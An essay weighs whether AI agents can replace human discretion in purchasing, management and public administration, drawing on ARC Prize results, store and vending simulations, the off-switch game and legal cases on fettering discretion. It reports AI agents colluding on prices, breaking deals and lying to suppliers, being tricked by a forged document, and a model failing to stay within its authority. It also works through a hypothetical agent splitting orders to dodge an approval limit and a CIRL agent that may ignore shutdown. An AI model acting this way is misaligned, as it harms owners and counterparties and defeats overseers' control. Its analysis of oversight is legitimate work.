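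The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against comparing the higher figure with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the standard harness. The right number for comparing models is 62.7%. A company choosing a purchasing agent might care more about the higher figure, since it would use whatever memory the developer supplied. Memory evidently matters a great deal, because Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's features even at its lowest reasoning setting.

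ARC Prize had expected people to keep learning from fewer actions than machines. It tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With OpenAI's features, Astra needed fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. People were still much cheaper. The standard run cost $26,098, or roughly $475 for each of the 55 games, while the human players received about $13 a game, plus $5 for each one they completed.

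These results make part of Fagan's argument outdated. Astra worked out each game while playing it, with no retraining, so a change of rules would not necessarily give a human opponent even three days' advantage. But ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, and are not as open-ended as the real world. A player who tries a move sees the result at once, and the same move always has the same effect. A copper buyer who tries a new supplier may wait months for the result, the supplier may behave differently once it has the contract, and there is no definite sign that the buyer has succeeded.

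### Machines in charge of a business

Some experiments have come closer to executive work. In 2024, researchers connected with the University of Cambridge put GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models, in charge of a simulated car company. *AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs*, in the *Harvard Business Review*, compares its results with those of 344 people who played the same game, including students and senior executives from a bank in South Asia. GPT-4o did better than the best of them on most measures, but the simulated board dismissed it sooner. The model had tuned the company closely to existing conditions and coped badly with sudden shocks, such as a collapse in demand during a pandemic. This is no longer good evidence for keeping human executives, because GPT-4o is no longer a leading model.

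In *Project Vend*, the AI developer Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small, real store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model, nicknamed Claudius, lost money. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and for a time it claimed to be a person in a blue blazer. Claudius failed at ordinary shopkeeping because it gave in to customers who asked for a discount, and no unexpected event caused its losses.

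Anthropic then ran a second phase with newer models and better tools. It also put Claudius under an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, direct discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, and the shop gave more refunds and store credit instead. The two agents also spent nights exchanging messages about eternal transcendence. The supervisor was built from much the same model as the shopkeeper, and it seems to have shared its tendency to please people.

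Claudius, an adaptable agent, became a better shopkeeper when its owners took away some of its discretion. Procedures helped more than the supervisor did, and Anthropic found that one of the most effective changes was to make Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting to a customer.

The shop also nearly made a contract similar to the copper company's. An engineer suggested agreeing a price in advance for a large quantity of onions to be delivered in January. Both agents supported the plan until someone told them that a US law of 1958 bans trading in onion futures. The *Wall Street Journal* tried a similar machine in its newsroom in late 2025. Reporters used a forged document to convince the agents that the board had taken away the chief executive's powers, and the machine gave away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation. A new human shopkeeper might also believe a forged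 document, but would probably call someone to check before acting on it.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulation that Andon Labs uses to test agents over longer periods. An agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year, setting prices, ordering stock, negotiating with suppliers and paying daily fees. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and deliveries can arrive late. The main score is an average over five runs, because an agent that does well once may fail the next time.

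In the summer of 2026, Andon Labs ran a simulation in which three AI models operated competing vending machines on a busy San Francisco street for a year. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models could email one another under pseudonyms and soon coordinated their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) adds that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, far more than its rivals, and lied to suppliers.

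In little more than a year, the models went from giving away tungsten cubes to outmanoeuvring one another, although a simulated street is easier to manage than an office full of real customers. The competition ranks the models against each other, so it does not show how a human manager would have done. Its designers had also anticipated the kinds of disruption it included.

### Adapting beyond the owners' aims

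A human manager who had earned $11,182 in this way might have lost her job. In the United States, competitors who agree to fix prices commit a crime, even if they later cheat on the agreement. The models responded intelligently to their circumstances, but they were pursuing a year-end balance, while real owners also want to avoid legal trouble. Machines that can adapt may do so towards the wrong aim, or beyond the authority anyone gave them, which is a different objection from the older one that machines could not adapt.

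Suppose the copper company tells its agent to secure 500 tonnes at about $9,000 a tonne, or $4.5 million in total, and forbids any order above $1 million without approval. A pre-programmed system would stop and report that it had reached its limit. An agent that searches for ways round obstacles might place five orders of $900,000 each, using the same ability that lets it find copper during a strike. Human buyers split orders too, which is why auditors check for it. But a buyer who is caught may lose her career, and a company with forty plants employs forty different buyers. If the company runs the same agent at every plant, a mistake at one is likely to appear at the others.

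Developers' own tests support this concern. In early September 2026, OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* called the model "our most aligned model" and told users that they could delegate tasks to it with greater confidence. Later that month, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the new model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authority in internal tests. People found the problem before the public could use the model, so human control worked here. But the newer model was not automatically better at respecting limits, and a company that judges agents only by how well they adapt would not learn this.

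### When the owners are unsure what they want

Part of the difficulty is stating an aim correctly. Cox illustrates this with a children's television programme in which the children ask a robot to make sure they never have to clean their playroom again. The robot reasons that the room would stay clean without children, and puts them in the rubbish. The children knew what they wanted but said it badly. Computer scientists call this the value alignment problem.

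Cox is more interested in people who don't know what they ought to want, a condition philosophers call normative uncertainty. The copper company's owners could be uncertain in this way about the smelter that may be poisoning villagers, even if they agreed with one another and knew every fact about the river.

Cox gives two reasons why it is a mistake for the owners to program the machine with only the view they find most plausible. Suppose they think it slightly more likely than not that a company need only obey the law, and two lawful suppliers offer the same price, but one has a worse pollution record. Either supplier is acceptable on the favoured view, but only the cleaner one is acceptable on the other. Buying from the cleaner supplier is therefore right whichever view is correct, but a machine programmed with only the favoured view might choose the more polluting one.

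The second mistake is to ignore the stakes. Suppose the owners are 90% confident that they may buy from the cheap smelter and that refusing would be a minor mistake, with a badness of 1. The other 10% is the chance that buying would be a grave wrong, with a badness of 50. The expected badness of buying is then 0.1 × 50 = 5, and that of refusing is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The owners should refuse, although they think buying is probably permissible, whereas a machine given only the view they favour would buy every time.

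Cox argues that a machine could do this multiplication itself only if both views measure mistakes on the same scale, and often they do not. Under one view, mistakes might be measured in dollars, while under the other, no sum of money justifies the harm. Nobody can then say that one mistake is 50 times as bad as the other. Philosophers have not agreed on a solution, and Cox does not claim to have one.

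The owners still have to decide something, so Cox asks how much they should decide at once, which she calls the scope of choice. A diner can order a set menu for the whole week or choose each dish at mealtime. Programming a machine in the standard way settles many cases together, which is sometimes sensible. Good drivers decide in advance not to swerve for squirrels, because swerving would probably put them in a ditch. The rule works badly for kangaroos, but where kangaroos are rare, a car that always follows it may be safer overall than a person who swerves by instinct. Much of a court's job, by contrast, is to decide hard cases, and a judge who decides them one at a time does not have to settle what she thinks about all the others.

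On this account, the company has a reason to have a person decide about the polluting smelter even if she is no wiser than the machine. She can make that decision without settling how much weight to give every possible harm. A new case may also show the owners that they were less sure of their principles than they had thought.

Cox does not think this gives people a general advantage. She argues that a judge who responds sensibly to her own uncertainty will often be unable to give an explanation that matches how she decided, although many writers prefer human decision-makers because they can explain themselves. The copper manager might refuse the smelter because of a 10% chance of doing something terrible, then write a memorandum saying only that the company does not buy from polluters. Machines also need not settle everything in advance. Cox discusses "assistance games", in which a machine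 tries to achieve a person's aim without knowing for certain what it is. Such a machine acts cautiously and asks questions, which narrows the scope of choice, but it needs somebody to answer them.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when a machine of this sort would let a person stop it. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the machine off. Suppose the action is worth *U* to the person, an amount the machine is uncertain about, and switching off is worth zero. If the machine does not wait, the best expected value it can get is the larger of E[*U*] and 0. If it waits for someone who always judges correctly, the expected value is E[max(*U*, 0)], which is never smaller. The same inequality made it worthwhile for owners to let a manager decide later,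 and the machine is now in the owners' position. The person's veto is valuable because it gives the machine information about the aim.

For example, suppose the copper company's agent has found an order that is worth $100,000 to the owners unless they would object to the supplier, in which case it costs them $300,000. If the agent puts the chance of an objection at *p*, and the human buyer who reviews the order judges it wrongly with probability *e*, asking is worth, in thousands of dollars,

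100(1 − *p*)(1 − *e*) − 300*pe*.

| Chance of an objection | Acting at once | Asking a buyer who never errs | Error rate above which asking is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 80 | 43% |
| 2% | 92 | 98 | 5.8% |
| 0.1% | 99.6 | 99.9 | 0.3% |

Even a careless buyer is worth asking when the agent is quite unsure, but when the agent is nearly certain, asking helps only if the buyer is almost perfectly accurate. The studies of overrides give little reason to expect such accuracy. If each review costs $1,000 of the buyer's time, asking is not worthwhile in the bottom row, however accurate the buyer is. As machines learn what their owners want, the owners gain less by checking, which is a more exact version of Fagan's prediction that oversight will erode.

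But the calculation uses the agent's own estimate of *p*, which may be wrong. Suppose the agent puts the chance of an objection at 0.1% when it is really 20%, and the buyer errs 1% of the time. By its own estimate, the agent should act without asking. In fact, acting is worth $20,000 on average, while asking would have been worth $78,600. The agent therefore skips the veto when the owners most need it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Ryan Carey, 2018) makes this objection and shows that a machine built on these principles may ignore an instruction to shut down if its programmers gave it a faulty model of what people want.

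One response is to let people veto the machine's decisions whether or not it doubts them. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight, even when it is confident in its own reasoning, because flawed training could have given it mistaken values that it cannot detect. This comes close to a fixed rule, although the constitution mostly prefers judgement. Like other fixed rules, it will sometimes give the wrong result, because people will sometimes stop a machine that was right. Anthropic accepts that loss for now and expects to allow more autonomy as trust grows, which will require some way to check whether a model's values are sound.

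The copper company has to decide which orders its buyer should review. If it sends him all 1,000 orders a year and only one or two deserve an objection, he will probably start approving them without reading them, and his review will add nothing. If the agent chooses which orders to send and is overconfident, it will send too few. The company could instead set the conditions for review itself, such as the first order from any new supplier, or any order that takes a month's total with one supplier above $1 million. The second condition would catch the five orders of $900,000, unless the agent spread them over five suppliers.

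## How the law keeps decisions open, and when it requires a person

The copper company can choose which of its agent's orders a person reviews, if any. Governments and company boards have less freedom, because courts have long stopped them from giving up certain powers. Judges developed these doctrines for contracts, policies and takeovers, and lawyers now have to work out how they apply to machines.

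### Promises and policies of the state

During the First World War, Britain was holding neutral ships in its ports. The Swedish owners of the steamer *Amphitrite* asked the British legation in Stockholm whether the ship could leave if it brought an approved cargo, and the legation promised that it could. The first voyage went as agreed. After the second, the authorities refused to let the ship leave, and the owners sold it and sued for their loss.

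Mr Justice Rowlatt dismissed the claim in 1921. He held that a government cannot by contract "fetter its future executive action", because the needs of the community must determine that action when the question arises. His reasoning resembles Hamilton's, since nobody in 1918 could say which ships Britain would need a few months later. But he made an exception for commercial contracts, which a government must perform or pay damages for breaking. The exception is hard to apply, because the owners had brought Britain a cargo in return for a promise, which looks much like a commercial bargain.

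Courts have still enforced some inconvenient promises despite this principle. In 1926 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted that a body with statutory powers may not give them up by contract, but it upheld an electricity supplier's promise to charge no more than people paid in neighbouring Southport. Setting a price was part of running the business and did not stop the supplier from doing its public duty.

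Officials can also give up discretion without promising anything, by following a policy so strictly that they allow no exceptions. English lawyers call this fettering one's discretion, and the leading case is *British Oxygen* (1971). A ministry could pay grants towards new industrial equipment, but its policy was to refuse them for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each, and received no grant for them.

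The House of Lords upheld the policy. Lord Reid accepted that a ministry with many similar applications will develop a policy precise enough to count as a rule, and saw no objection if the ministry was "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say". The ministry did not have to hold a hearing in person or agree with what it heard. In a later case, the Lords let the Home Secretary refuse early parole to certain prisoners in all but exceptional circumstances.

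Lord Reid's condition is a practical way to deal with cases that nobody foresaw. An applicant whose case the ministry never thought of can usually recognise this and write a letter. Officials have to read the letters, but they have to think afresh only about applications that raise a new point, so the ministry keeps most of the savings that Kaplow attributes to rules.

### Boards and their successors

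Company law has a similar principle. Under section 141(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, which governs many large American companies, a board of directors manages the business or directs its management, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. The Delaware courts have relied on this section to strike down arrangements that prevent directors from using their own judgement.

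The Delaware Supreme Court considered one such arrangement in *Quickturn v. Shapiro* (1998, reproduced on FindLaw). Quickturn's board, which was resisting a hostile bid from Mentor Graphics, had a "poison pill", a plan that makes a takeover ruinously expensive unless the board cancels it. Mentor planned to have stockholders elect a new board that would cancel the plan, so Quickturn's directors amended it to stop a newly elected board from cancelling it for six months if that would help a bidder who had backed the board's election.

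The directors said they wanted to give their successors time to learn what the company was worth. The court held the amendment invalid, although it restricted only one power for six months. Selling the company was too important a decision for one board to withhold from the next, and Quickturn's charter did not limit the board's power to make it. Stockholders gain little from replacing their directors if the new ones must continue the old board's policies.

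In *Omnicare v. NCS Healthcare* (2003), the Delaware Supreme Court voted three to two not to enforce a merger arrangement that left the directors no way to withdraw. NCS was close to insolvency when it agreed to merge with Genesis. Its board promised to hold a stockholder vote on the merger even if the board changed its mind, and two stockholders with a majority of the votes committed themselves to approving it. Omnicare then offered more than twice as much. The court held that the board should have kept a "fiduciary out", a clause that lets directors withdraw when their duties to stockholders require it.

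### The investment bank and its founder

A more recent dispute concerned limits on a board that reached well beyond a merger. Ken Moelis took his investment bank public in 2014, and the day before trading began, the company signed an agreement with him and three of his affiliates. The board needed his written consent before taking eighteen kinds of action, which together covered nearly everything a board does. The board could not end the agreement, and Moelis kept his rights after his share of the votes fell below half.

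A pension fund that owned shares in the bank sued in 2023. The bank replied that every contract limits a board. A promise to buy from only one supplier, for example, stops a company from buying from another, and nobody thinks it violates section 141(a). Vice Chancellor J. Travis Laster compared this argument to the ancient paradox of the heap, which concludes that no heap can exist because adding one grain never turns a few grains into a heap. In *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, Laster (2024) pointed out that people can still tell a housecat from a lion, and courts can tell a supply contract from an agreement about who runs the company. The bank's agreement had no commercial transaction behind it and mostly bound the board itself. He held its consent requirements void.

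The copper company's five-year contract would be valid under this test because it is an exchange with an outsider and the board still runs the business. Rowlatt's exception for commercial contracts makes a similar distinction for governments.

Three months after the ruling, Delaware legislators introduced a bill to undo its effects, according to The National Law Review's *Delaware High Court Finds Investor Pact Suit Delay Fatal, Clarifies “Void/Voidable” Difference*. The resulting section 122(18) lets a company agree by contract to avoid certain actions, or to take them only with a stockholder's consent, without putting these limits in its charter. It does not apply to lawsuits already pending on 1 August 2024.

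The pension fund's case therefore continued under the old law, and the fund lost on appeal in January 2026. According to Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss (2026), in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*, the state's supreme court held that the fund sued too late, nine years after the agreement. The delay would not have mattered if the agreement had been void from the start. But the bank could lawfully have put the same terms in its charter, so the court treated them as at most voidable, meaning they stay in effect unless someone challenges them in time. The court did not decide whether the terms violated section 141(a).

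Companies can now also settle such disputes by adding an exception. The founders of Goosehead, an insurance business, had a veto over many board decisions for as long as they owned a tenth of the shares. In 2022 the company made their thirty-year-old son its chief financial officer, and its shares fell by more than 21% in a day. A stockholder sued. In *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc*, Laster (2026) approved a settlement in June that lets the board act without the founders' consent if it reasonably determines that its duties require this. The board must normally give them notice and a hearing first, and they can challenge its reasons in court. This resembles Lohmann's costly exception, and here the cost is a possible lawsuit.

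Delaware law therefore supports continuing discretion less than *Quickturn* alone suggests. Boards may not quietly limit their successors' powers, but companies can give up much of their flexibility through the charter or, since 2024, by agreement with a stockholder. Legislators evidently thought some investors had good reasons to want a board that could not change its mind.

### Less reliable promises

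The two dissenting judges in *Omnicare* raised the main objection to all these doctrines. NCS had looked for a buyer for a long time, and Genesis would not commit itself unless the board did too. If courts refuse to enforce such promises, a bidder may offer less or stay away, and the next company in trouble may have no deal at all.

Whether the objection succeeds depends on how likely a rival bid is. Suppose a failing company can sell itself for $100 million if it promises to consider no other offer. Without that promise the bidder will pay only $80 million, but the company can accept $150 million if a rival appears. If the chance of a rival is *p*, staying free to accept a rival offer is worth 80 + 70*p* million dollars on average, which exceeds 100 only if *p* is above about 29%. If the first bidder would walk away without the promise, that freedom is worth only 150*p*, and *p* has to exceed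 two-thirds. A court that hears the case after a rival has appeared already knows about the better offer, so the promise is bound to look foolish. This is the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described, with judges in the position of the official who decides late.

Delaware's judges have since softened the rule. In 2011 the trial court refused to stop a merger whose agreement had no fiduciary out. Holders of a majority of the shares had consented the day after the company signed, so the board had been bound for only a day.

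The *Amphitrite* ruling is harsher on the person who relied on the promise, because it leaves the government free to act and also excuses it from paying damages. The US Supreme Court treated these as separate matters in *United States v. Winstar* (1996). In the 1980s, regulators had persuaded healthy savings institutions to take over failing ones by promising them favourable accounting treatment. Congress withdrew that treatment in 1989, and regulators then seized some of the buyers for having too little capital. The court left Congress free to change the law but held that the government owed damages for breaking its contracts.

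English courts have sometimes gone further and enforced the promise. A health authority had moved several severely disabled people into a purpose-built house and told them it would be their home for life, then decided to close it because it was expensive to run. In *Coughlan* (1999), the Court of Appeal held that the authority could not break such a specific promise to so few people just to save money. The authority kept the discretion to break it if an overriding public interest, such as a real emergency, required it.

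A government that pays damages for breaking a promise can still respond to changed circumstances, and people have less reason to distrust its promises. Damages don't work for every promise, because some losses are too large or too hard to value. A promise to hold inflation down affects everyone, and no court could calculate what each saver lost. But Rowlatt's case concerned a single ship, and he could have let Britain keep it and ordered the government to pay the owners.

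### Following a score

Suppose a ministry buys copper using software that scores suppliers from 0 to 100, and refuses to deal with any that score below 60. Under *British Oxygen*, the cut-off is lawful if officials will consider objections. If a firm scoring 55 writes that the software has confused it with a bankrupt company of the same name, an official who replies only that the score is below 60 has refused to decide. Someone has to read the letter and be able to correct the mistake.

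Officials relied on other people's numbers long before machine learning. For more than forty years, Singapore's Registrar of Vehicles based a registration fee on the customs service's valuation of each imported car. When an importer, Komoco Motors, disputed the fee, the Registrar answered that the policy was very clear. A High Court judge found that she had closed her mind. The Court of Appeal disagreed in 2008. It held that she could treat the valuation as correct until someone showed otherwise, and that Komoco had offered nothing that customs had not already considered.

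A court that took the same view of software would let officials presume that a score is right, leaving the supplier to prove it wrong. That may be much harder than disputing a customs valuation, because the supplier may not know which of a hundred facts produced the 55, whereas Komoco at least knew what its cars had sold for.

Officials also may not let someone else make the final decision for them. In *Ellis v. Dubowski* (1921), a committee that licensed cinemas had allowed them to show only films certified by the British Board of Film Censors, a body set up by the film industry. The court held the condition unlawful because it made the board's verdict final. A ministry that must accept whatever score a vendor supplies is in much the same position as that committee.

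American courts have allowed scores on similar terms. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consider a commercial risk score when sentencing, provided it did not determine the sentence and came with written warnings about its limits. None of these rulings prevents an official from following a score in nearly every case, and the last two offer little guidance on how to detect an official who has stopped exercising judgment.

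Counting how often an official disagrees with the ministry's software is not enough to show whether the official is checking its results. Suppose the software is wrong about 1% of suppliers. An official who catches every error will still agree with it 99% of the time, and has about a 13% chance of finding nothing to correct in 200 cases. Someone who approves all 200 unread will also have no corrections on record. Planted errors, like those suggested for testing purchasing staff, would show which of the two is checking.

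### Decisions without a mind

Germany set a clearer limit in section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, which took effect in 2017. An authority may issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision allows it and the decision involves neither discretion nor any margin of judgement in assessing the facts. With the necessary legislation, a machine could therefore apply "buy at the lowest price" to a list of valid bids, but not "buy on reasonable terms". Officials may still use software as an aid, so the section does not stop a person from copying the machine's answer.

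The restriction is meant to protect human judgement, but it could also lead to laws that leave less room for it, because legislators can expand automation by removing discretion. A statute that grants a benefit "in cases of hardship" needs an official, while one that grants it to anyone with an income below €12,000 does not. Some people just above the limit will be in hardship, and no one will have the power to help them.

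The Australian case *Pintarich v. Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows how requiring a human mind behind a decision can hurt the person affected. Mr Pintarich owed tax and interest. The tax office sent him a template-generated letter stating that about $839,000 would settle the debt if he paid by a certain date. He paid, but the office later demanded more interest, arguing that the official responsible had never decided to waive it.

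Two of the three judges agreed with the office. They held that a decision normally requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion, and that the letter met only the second requirement. Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the law had to adapt now that agencies commonly decide complex matters without anyone thinking about them, and that people should be able to rely on what an agency sends them.

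The majority's view implies that there may be no decision for a court to review if no one has thought about the case, so an agency could avoid review by removing its staff. Australian legislators have prevented this in several areas, including migration and social security, with statutes that treat a computer's output as the decision of the official in charge. The official is then responsible for the result, which is a more useful rule than one that depends on whether anyone thought about the case.

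### European rights to a person

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and affect them legally or in a similarly serious way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, permitted by legislation, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for someone to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. The article protects only human beings, so it would cover a job applicant rejected by the copper company's software, but not a smelter.

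The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because a bank could have a clerk approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it, even though the bank formally decides whether to lend.

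Some governments have since moved towards allowing more automation. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the general restriction on automated decisions that Britain had inherited from the EU. The Act allows such decisions with safeguards, but keeps a stricter rule for those that use sensitive data such as health records. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could count an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

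Article 14 of the EU AI Act instead regulates how developers build systems for "high-risk" uses, including hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Two people must confirm most identifications based on faces or other bodily features.

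These duties are not yet in force. They were due in August 2026 for most uses, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Once in force, Article 14 will require that a person be able to step in, but not that a person make each decision. Trials of human oversight examined by Green and others suggest that this person will often fail to step in when it matters.

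In *Conclusions*, the last chapter of a book on governments' use of algorithms, Smuha (2024) finds both laws insufficient. She objects that the AI Act largely imposes the same obligations on public authorities as on companies, although only the authorities apply laws to people who cannot go elsewhere. She also reads the Act as preventing member states from giving their citizens stronger protection. On that reading, a country that wanted a person to decide every benefits claim might have to defend that policy under EU law.

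### Boards that use AI

Delaware requires every director to be a natural person, so a company there cannot give a program a seat on its board. It can still let a program do much of the board's work. The German law professor Katja Langenbucher argues that directors may draw on AI but must own the resulting decision, which means keeping the power to overrule the AI.

The Delaware cases give some idea of how courts might enforce this. In the *Moelis* opinion, Laster quotes the law professor Stephen Bainbridge's remark that "the power to review is the power to decide". If software proposes a merger and the board can refuse, the board decides. But if the board may merge only when the software approves, the software has the kind of veto Ken Moelis had. A contract that stopped the next board from switching the software off for six months would look much like Quickturn's poison pill, at least if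 the software controlled something as important as a sale of the company.

The 2024 legislation would probably not make such a contract valid. Section 122(18) concerns agreements with stockholders, and most software vendors are not stockholders. According to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Controversial Moelis Decision*, the legislation also made clear that a contract delegating board-level authority to an officer or agent remains subject to section 141(a). Software that orders copper does not raise the same problem, because boards have always delegated purchasing.

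Langenbucher's condition protects the company only if the board keeps enough knowledge and time to use its power to overrule the software. Directors who have dismissed the staff who understood the software, or who receive its proposal an hour before the deadline, may have no basis for refusing it, even though they keep the formal power to do so.

### Someone to question, remove and persuade

Most of the reasons given so far for human discretion depend on people making better decisions, or at least correcting some bad ones. Those reasons would no longer apply if software became more accurate than officials at every task. Reasons that concern the relation between the person who decides and everyone else would still apply.

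The law professor Michael Livermore argues in The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* that liberal democracies depend on friction. Officials argue with one another, talk back to their superiors and delay orders they oppose, which makes it harder for a government to act hastily or tyrannically. An algorithm follows its instructions, so people who object have "no one to persuade" and can change the outcome only by getting someone to rewrite the program.

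Livermore's main example is Albania, whose government announced that an AI avatar would choose the winners of all public contracts, worth more than a billion dollars a year. He thinks this may be defensible, because corruption is a serious problem there and purchasing looks like a technical task. But contracts also distribute power. An official who steers work to a newly arrived community may be bringing it into political life, and software designed to stop corrupt officials from awarding contracts to their cousins may also block this. A governing coalition that writes the criteria could also use them to exclude its rivals.

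Livermore's concern remains even with a person in the loop. He imagines a legion of workers alone in their cubicles, each clicking "approve". They could all be human and still offer no resistance, because resistance comes from institutions in which people can disagree and win.

Machines may not be as obedient as he assumes. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, on the grounds that such attempts have always needed the cooperation of many people. If this works, a government that replaced its officials with Claude would still meet some refusals. But one company would have decided what every copy refuses, whereas a citizen who fails to convince one human official can try another.

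Friction also harms people, because an official who is independent enough to delay an unjust order can also delay a just one, or quietly turn away applicants he dislikes. Some Kentucky judges seem to have used their independence against Black defendants in a similar way. Livermore's argument is strongest for powers that a government could use to keep itself in office, such as policing, and weak for renewing parking permits.

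A second reason is accountability. From 2015, Australia's government used a computer program to claim back welfare payments, in a scheme known as Robodebt. The program often spread a person's annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits while unemployed would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, even when they had no income, and would receive a demand for money they did not owe. The government wrongly pursued hundreds of thousands of people under the scheme.

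A royal commission later questioned ministers and officials in public, including Scott Morrison, who had been the minister for social services when the scheme took shape and had since been prime minister. Only people, not the program, could answer the commission's questions or lose their careers over the scheme. But the commission did not report until 2023, after voters had removed Morrison's government. Officials had also received legal advice in 2014 that cast doubt on the method, and the scheme went ahead anyway, so the friction that Livermore values did not stop it.

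Robodebt also shows that people can be held accountable for automated decisions they did not make individually. The commission wanted to know who had approved the scheme and who had ignored the warnings. This kind of accountability requires someone with authority over the whole system, but it does not by itself require a person to look at every case.

### Coglianese's defence of automation

The American law professor Cary Coglianese thinks that governments can automate much of their work without abandoning the principles of administrative law. Those principles exist largely to control officials, who may be biased, lazy or corrupt. Software works toward whatever objective its designers set, so if the designers answer to the public, he expects it to carry out the law more faithfully than thousands of employees would. Software also needs precise instructions, which could lead legislators to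 state their aims more clearly.

He answers the complaint that machine learning is too opaque for government by noting that courts have never required officials to explain their instruments fully. An official who fines a food company for keeping its stock too warm must show that the thermometer is accurate, but need not explain how it works. Similarly, an agency could describe what its software is for, what data it uses and how its results compared with those of the existing process when the agency tested it.

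A software program's judgement of whether a person is too ill to work is harder to check than a thermometer's reading. Anyone can compare the reading with another thermometer's, but the program is usually compared with the judgement of the officials it would replace. In 2011 the Houston school district declined to renew more than 200 teachers' contracts because of low scores from a secret formula meant to measure how much their pupils had learned. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' claim of unfair procedure to go ahead, because they could not find out whether their scores were even calculated correctly. The two sides then settled.

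Coglianese's stronger point is that people are also opaque and inconsistent. In a 2011 study of the fifteen most active judges in one disability benefits appeals office, some granted fewer than 10% of claims and others more than 90%. If the office distributed cases roughly at random, an applicant's chances depended far more on the judge than on the illness. Each judge gave reasons, but the reasons cannot explain a difference that large.

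American law limits how far anyone may question an official. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), lawyers had examined the Secretary of Agriculture at length about how he had studied the record before setting certain prices. The Supreme Court said this should not have happened, and compared it to questioning a judge about his deliberations. Citizens can usually obtain an official's stated reasons, but these may not match how the official decided, as Cox observed of judges. Legislative committees and royal commissions have more freedom to ask, but they look at very few decisions.

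Coglianese's argument about corruption is less convincing. Someone who wanted to steer a thousand contracts through two hundred officials would have to bribe or threaten many of them, and one might expose the scheme. With software, a single change to the criteria could be enough. Smuha warns that a well-meaning government may build such a system and leave it to a successor with worse intentions. Coglianese's argument depends mostly on his condition that designers must answer to the public, which is least likely to hold when people need it most.

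He does think automation could remove empathy, which is valuable. People who depend on a government's decision want someone to listen to them, and the way officials treat them affects whether they accept the result. Yet he rejects a right to a human decision, because it would preserve all the faults of human judgement to keep one of its virtues. He suggests a right to human empathy instead. Software would decide, and staff freed from paperwork would have time to talk to people. By one estimate, federal employees spend only 2% of their time communicating with anyone outside their agencies.

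Lord Reid's test requires someone who can act on what an applicant says, so a sympathetic listener who cannot change anything would not satisfy it. The test still allows a good deal of automation. Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims a year. Spending half an hour on each would take officials 50,000 hours. If software decided all the claims and 2% of applicants asked for an hour with an official who could overturn the result, officials would need 2,000 hours, a little more than one person's working year. But this arrangement would miss applicants who never realise that the software was wrong, and those who are too ill or too discouraged to complain.
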